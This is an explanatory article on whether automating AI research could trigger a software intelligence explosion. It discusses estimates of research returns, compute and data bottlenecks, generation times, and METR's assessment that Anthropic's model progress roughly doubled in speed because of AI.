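Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. In continuous growth rates, where 0.69 means doubling every year, compute grew at about 1.3 a year, staff at about 0.85, and the training efficiency of language models at about 1.1. Compute made up roughly two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight. With that weighting, research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of input gives an r of about 0.96, which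 is so close to 1 that a small error in any of the figures could push it above 1.

### Why the true value could be higher or lower

The most serious problem is that AI companies were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. So some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the growing supply of chips. If so, r would be lower than the historical data suggest in a software intelligence explosion, where the supply of chips stays roughly fixed.

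Ho and Whitfill show that if compute provides two thirds of the research input and labour one third, increasing labour alone has a third of the effect of increasing both. Every estimate of r then falls by a factor of three, and even the highest, 1.9, becomes about 0.63. This calculation still assumes that extra researchers can make up for some of the missing compute. If they can't, a fixed supply of chips prevents an explosion whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months therefore depends on the large assumption that compute is not a bottleneck.

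Other errors make the estimates too low. Researchers borrow ideas from other fields, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. The transformer's "residual connections", for example, owe much to computer vision. OpenAI's figures similarly miss the academic research it draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. And if a genius can do what no number of mediocre researchers can, more capable AI would add more research labour than the model assumes.

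The speed of an explosion is even less certain than whether r is above 1, because speed depends on the gap between λ and β, while r is their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β reliably on their own, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

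The equation may also be wrong for this purpose. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times over in a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that caps the benefit of adding researchers at any given level of software quality, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

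### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Because all these causes are mixed in the historical records, Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on the same records will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve the software. If those with small budgets did nearly as well as the rest, compute would be less of a bottleneck than its share of spending suggests. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would separate the gains due to better data from those due to better algorithms.

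Such experiments are limited because testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford. A commenter on the article doubted the whole approach and suggested studying the abilities AI still needs for research, such as learning from little data or continuing to learn on the job. That would help estimate when full automation will arrive, but it wouldn't measure how strongly progress would speed up further progress afterwards.

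Companies could also narrow the uncertainty by publishing data they already have. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure growth in research effort by adding up growth in human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. They ask AI companies for detailed figures on experimental compute. Publishing these figures would cost less than running new experiments, but it would not separate the effects of labour and compute if both continue to grow together.

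### More copies or better researchers?

The standard model treats a better AI system as equivalent to more researchers. Ord therefore says it describes an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may set a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a less favourable result by considering the tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour, while greater capability reduces the share of human-only tasks. Each has its own returns, and whether there is an explosion depends on the smaller of the two. Suppose that doubling software quality doubles the amount of AI labour, but total research capacity rises by only 41%, or half a doubling on a logarithmic scale, because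 the extra AI copies mostly have to wait for people to finish the human-only tasks. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, r then falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

These conclusions are compatible, because Ord's lower bound applies once AI can do research as well as people. Before that point, cheaper AI labour is not enough for AI research to speed itself up.

### The time between generations

The standard model also treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. But a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can do research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and it changes the shape an explosion could take.

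Suppose a feedback loop is so strong that the amount of improvement equals the square of current ability, starting from an ability of 1, with a generation time of three months. In the continuous model, ability becomes infinite after three months. If the gains arrive only at the end of each generation, ability is 2 after three months, 6 after six months, 42 after nine, 1,806 after a year and about 3.3 million after fifteen months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite. No feedback, however strong, can produce infinite growth in a finite time while the generation time stays above some minimum.

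To reach infinity in a finite time, the generations have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time. Halving the length each time is quick enough, as in Solomonoff's example. If the generations instead last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first, their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many can't fit into a finite time. If the generations shorten quickly enough, even a small fixed gain in each one is sufficient. Ord concludes that shortening the generations matters more for this kind of growth than increasing the gain from each one.

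AI systems might be able to shorten the loop themselves. Ord discusses a case from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which each generation of AI slightly speeds up the training and running of the next. If such gains continued forever, they could produce unlimited AI labour by a finite date. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that the gains would continue forever, and Ord expects that training time can't fall below some minimum.

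In Chan and colleagues' example, this minimum could matter early, because from the third doubling onwards, software quality doubles in less than the three months that a large training run can take today. To keep to the 17-month schedule, developers would have to shorten training runs, improve finished models without retraining, or make much larger gains with each new model.

Ord considers a different path plausible, in which progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed, and then levels off as the systems approach some limit. Measuring r during the temporary acceleration could make the explosion look more open-ended than it is.

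Ord therefore thinks measured returns above 1 are only limited evidence of an explosion, and returns below 1 only limited evidence against one. He suggests also tracking how the returns change and how far the generation time can fall, and thinks governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. A rapidly rising time horizon is a poor substitute for these measurements, because it could become infinite just from a system being perfectly reliable at the kind of task tested, even if the system still lacked other abilities that research needs.

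A fast transition would not necessarily be safe even if AI research did not keep accelerating. If automation sped up research only once, by a factor of ten, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

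## What could stop or slow the loop?

Even with r above 1, there will be no explosion if the extra researchers have nothing useful to do. They need chips for their experiments, they may have to wait for people or for a training run to finish, and the systems they build need something to learn from.

### Compute for experiments

In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow much faster than the stock of chips, so each researcher would have fewer and fewer chips to experiment with. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments.

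Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and AI raises the research workforce to 10,000. The researchers might use the extra time to predict which experiments will fail or to design much smaller ones. The same chips would then produce far more progress, and economists would call thinking and compute substitutes. But if every idea needs its own full-sized experiment, thinking and compute are complements, and the company still tests only 100 ideas a month.

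The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research gets done when labour grows and compute doesn't, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2.58 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
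| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double the output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on prices. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2.58 will buy about six times as much compute per employee as before, while a company with a σ of 0 will buy the same amount per employee.

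Two models fitted to the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, give very different values for σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. The first model uses the raw amount of compute and estimates σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that the company can run, and estimates σ at about −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

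The models give different results because the largest training runs grew enormously over the decade. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace labor. But the growth in training runs made experiments near the frontier more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share on those experiments, as they would if labor couldn't easily replace them.

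If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as r is high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, so much easier that even a human research team of constant size could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because research cited in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* found that most R&D compute goes to internal research and producing data rather than to final training runs. The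 other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

Company records could decide between the two models. They would need to include how much compute went to experiments each year, how large those experiments were compared with the biggest training run, and how often improvements found in small runs still worked at full scale. If experiments stayed small while the leading AI models grew, and still found improvements that worked, raw compute would be the better measure. If companies had to enlarge their experiments in step with their AI models, the model based on frontier-scale experiments would be more accurate.

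The main way to make progress with limited compute is to learn more from small experiments. If training runs a thousandth the size of a leading model's give reliable results, a company can do a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research might improve the methods. But a thousandfold reduction is a one-time gain. If compute and labour are complements, progress would keep accelerating only if AI systems kept finding ways to shrink experiments.

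### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI can do 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the 90 hours shrink to 9, and the project takes 19 hours, about five times faster. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours. Even if AI works infinitely fast, people still need ten hours for their part, so the project can go at most ten times faster. If people's share of the work falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred times.

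So the limit depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In its model, research progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

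This result shows how a loop that is too weak to accelerate through software alone could still accelerate over several years if hardware improves and investment grows. It doesn't show that a company could have an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

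In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, models the case where the supply of chips is fixed. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but the share left to people keeps shrinking. The tenfold limit is also less strict than it looks, because it assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can make up for some missing human work by doing more of what AI can do. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well this substitution works, research capacity could rise up to about 370-fold if AI labour were unlimited and 10% of tasks could be done only by people.

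AI labour would not be unlimited, though, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli therefore estimates two kinds of returns, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. The estimates are 3.45 for the returns from AI taking over more tasks and 1.07 for the returns from AI doing more work per chip. Both are very uncertain, and either could be below 1. In simulations with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

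These figures suggest that human-only tasks are a smaller obstacle than the limit on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, so 49% is too high if either shortage would slow progress.

### Work that has to happen in order

The length of a training run limits how often the loop can repeat. Hiring ninety times as many researchers wouldn't shorten a three-month run to a day, because each step of training starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose a company spends three months on research and then three months training a new model. If AI did the research instantly, the company would still need three months per model, so it would produce new models only twice as often, though each could include far more new ideas.

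Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the time spent on training runs would slow the loop. They also think it is unclear how much of this delay developers could avoid by refining finished models or training more efficiently.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that all research has this problem to some degree. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could let them run many tests at once. The available tools therefore limit how many researchers can usefully work together at any given time.

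Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology", and what happens after automation depends on how fast they improve. If they keep pace with the research workforce, the standard model's results still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the workforce is developing, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may speed up progress, but progress won't keep accelerating.

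More chips would allow more experiments at the same time, but each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. It's impossible to avoid this wait by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion models to test.

Large groups of researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that loss and repetition will grow as developers add more compute and agents. AIs doing research have some advantages, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump when AI replaces human researchers. But copies also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer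 to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. How soon it would come depends on how much faster a team makes progress as it grows, which hardly anyone has studied. Researchers could measure this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much progress each team makes in a fixed time.

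### Data and feedback

Much of language models' knowledge comes from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write demonstrations for AI systems to learn from, but this may stop working once the systems are better than the experts.

In mathematics and coding, developers have found a way around the shortage. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so developers can have a model attempt a huge number of problems, use a program to discard the wrong answers, and train the next model on the right ones. They also build environments like video games, in which an AI system tries different actions and earns points for good results. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours this way.

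Parts of AI research suit this method. An agent can change a training program, check whether the model learns faster, and keep the change if it does. Other parts are harder to score. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that many research skills, such as judging which ideas are promising or running dozens of projects at once, come from experience, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He doubts that a more efficient learner would help, because nobody has recorded the data.

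Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and developers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks delays like these could stretch the takeoff by several years.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, expects AI researchers to find methods that need much less data. Human learning shows that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its driverless cars. Davidson thinks an AI system that could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery in simulations would have a general ability to learn, and might need only a little real-world data to confirm that the ability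 carries over.

The driving example exaggerates the difference, since the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Reed's example of chip production is also weaker than it seems, because a software intelligence explosion requires AI to be good at improving software, not at making chips, and many results in software are quick to measure.

The lack of data is therefore more likely to limit what an explosion produces than to prevent one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that AI becomes much better at a narrow set of AI research tasks without improving as much at most other work. In biology, for example, a model can't check within hours whether a drug slows human ageing. The loop itself could also stall if the narrow skills left out something AI research needs, such as the judgement Reed describes.

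### Physical limits

Physical limits mean every loop must level off eventually, but they needn't prevent an explosion from starting. Ord points out that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, even brief hyperbolic growth could cover a very wide range of capabilities.

How much progress speeds up therefore depends heavily on how much better software can get. In Chan and colleagues' example, where r is about 1.39 and nothing else gets in the way, progress would be about six times as fast once software was 100 times as good, and more than 200 times as fast if software could become a million times as good. Nobody knows what the limit is, but software has already improved a lot without reaching it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

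### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway explosion, even if AI does all the research. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

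Naam draws much of his evidence from AI companies and repeats it in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Its models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than those their coding test scores had suggested they could do alone. Anthropic gives more powerful AI much of the credit for keeping progress at its present speed, which suggests that much of AI's help offsets the rising difficulty of research.

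Each doubling of tokens came with only about 7% more experiments, as one would expect if chips for experiments were scarce. But companies run experiments to make discoveries, so if AI helps researchers choose better experiments, progress can speed up even if the number of experiments rises little. Some of the extra AI work may also have been waiting for people to direct or check it, and that delay would shrink as AI took over more tasks.

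The need for human help shows that full automation had not arrived by September 2026, but it doesn't show that the loop would be weak afterwards. In Tadepalli's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks, and recent trends suggest that it is probably shrinking fast enough. Diminishing returns don't necessarily make the loop weak either, because r already accounts for them and most central estimates of r are above 1.

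Naam's figure of five to ten is also uncertain. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but that paper estimates a much smaller gap. In its model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made research about 9% more productive, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. It has recently been getting stronger. Both calculations are rough, but in both, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

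The follow-up also argues that running many agents at once mostly solves problems faster and does much less to make harder problems solvable. If so, millions of AI researchers would contribute far less than their number suggests, as Trammell's ceiling also implies. In at least one counterexample, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

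*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI's progress in AI research to resemble its progress in mathematics. He argues that in both fields AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from neighbouring areas. But testing an idea for a better AI system may require an expensive experiment, whereas a computer can check a finished proof without training a new model. The comparison therefore works best for improvements that researchers can test in small, quick experiments.

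## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

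AI companies and their staff report much larger speedups, up to 52-fold, but these figures measure things such as code output, not the overall pace of AI research. An engineer who produces eight times as much code doesn't make the next model arrive eight times sooner.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

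The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many test scores into one number. METR compared Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

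The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's recent internal models.

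Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. So Anthropic seems to have doubled a pace that had nearly doubled not long before. The earlier jump also shows that a new training method can greatly speed up progress without AI doing much of the research, so we can't infer the cause of the latest acceleration from its timing.

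METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it by about 80% and other causes by about 20%. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

This attribution is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can look for acceleration in public test scores, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about its cause.

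METR disclosed some reasons for caution about that judgement. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But METR did more than repeat Anthropic's public claims. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

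Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. The company reaches it when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), though she did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

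The speedup was larger than people who study the subject expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Checkable tasks and judgement

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, but AI research also includes work that is harder to score. METR's next report, published on November 20, 2026, covers both kinds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

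The models did much worse when METR asked them to design new evaluations, which is a routine part of AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

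Part of the reason is that models can practise on code and mathematics problems that are checked automatically, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

A time horizon also measures performance only on self-contained tasks, while most projects that take people months require them to work together (METR, 2026). None of the tasks involves interacting with a person, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily take over every three-day job in a research team.

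METR saw the same weakness inside Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. The doubling therefore happened while people still chose the main directions. That is a larger effect than one might expect from assistants, but nobody has yet observed how fast research goes without people.

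### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. It also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that people would never have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they replaced much less than four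 years of human work. Human review of all this code has also become a bottleneck.

The 52-fold speedup comes from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model, and must make that program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so it doesn't mean that real training runs are 52 times as fast. The comparison with people is more useful because it shows that, within a year, AI went from below the level of a skilled researcher to far above it at one real part of the job, where a computer can check every attempt.

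Anthropic tried to measure models' judgement using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview had it 64% of the time in April 2026. This is good evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but poor evidence that it is as good as a researcher's, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

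Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole research project on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap a method could close between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

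The agents proposed and tested the ideas themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score the answers. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products. This matters for an intelligence explosion because better software speeds up the next round of research only if it works on the models that do the research. Agents that can test ideas on small models using little compute may find many that raise the score there but fail at full scale.

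A more direct sign of automation is how closely people have to supervise the work. By Anthropic's count, AI did 1% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If that 26% took people no time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would get about a third more done. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if people have to redo some of the AI's work.

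OpenAI published its own measurements in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Naam cites the growth in tokens and experiments per researcher, which doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. METR tried to estimate that kind of speedup at Anthropic. Token counts measure how much work OpenAI gives its models, and experiment counts don't account for the experiments' quality.

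### How much more do researchers get done?

In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second round in August 2025, after programmers had started using agents that write and run code on their own. The round covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

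METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back certain tasks in case they had to do them by hand, and one said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. These are the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder, and programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. So the slowdown found in early 2025 no longer applies to the tools people use, but the trial couldn't measure how large the speedup had become.

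An easier method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) describes surveys as flawed but useful, and says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. METR (2026) had also found serious problems with an earlier Anthropic survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse choice of answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

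"Four times as productive" is also a bigger claim than it may seem. In one interpretation, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could instead do all their work, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The post says AI was very unlikely to be helping Anthropic that much.

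Cotra infers an even larger figure from METR's result. Progress in AI comes from better software and more training compute. If the growth of compute hasn't sped up, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their own work has to speed up by more than software progress does. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so making software progress 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much labour. The table shows what this implies for different shares of earlier progress due to software.

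| Share of earlier progress from software | Software progress must be | Research labour must be |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 times as fast | 4 times as large |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times as fast | about 6 times as large |
| Half | 3 times as fast | 9 times as large |

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. That would be like giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold from the newest internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence.

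The estimate of 10 depends heavily on METR's estimate of 2. If software supplied half of earlier progress, a speedup of 1.3 would require about 2.6 times as much labour, while a speedup of 3 would require 25 times as much. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration.

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the models' poor judgement. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time choosing problems and interpreting results, and AI doesn't help with either, they can't become more than five times as productive while doing the same mix of work. Either AI already helps with judgement more than METR's tests suggest, or researchers can make up for its poor judgement by trying many more ideas, or the gain is well below tenfold.

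If Cotra is roughly right, though, chips are less of a bottleneck than the more pessimistic estimates imply. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equally important, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of software progress. Making progress 2.5 or 3 times as fast would require more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the public version of its findings doesn't establish how much extra compute for experiments may have contributed.

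### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Anthropic was still hiring people and adding chips, and AI could have given the pace only a one-time boost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore uses a stricter test, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. To meet it, progress would have to keep speeding up even if the number of people, the amount of training compute and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

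In the model, better software changes how hard further improvements are to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which makes research more productive. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if, with both effects combined, software that is 1% better leads to improvements arriving more than 1% faster.

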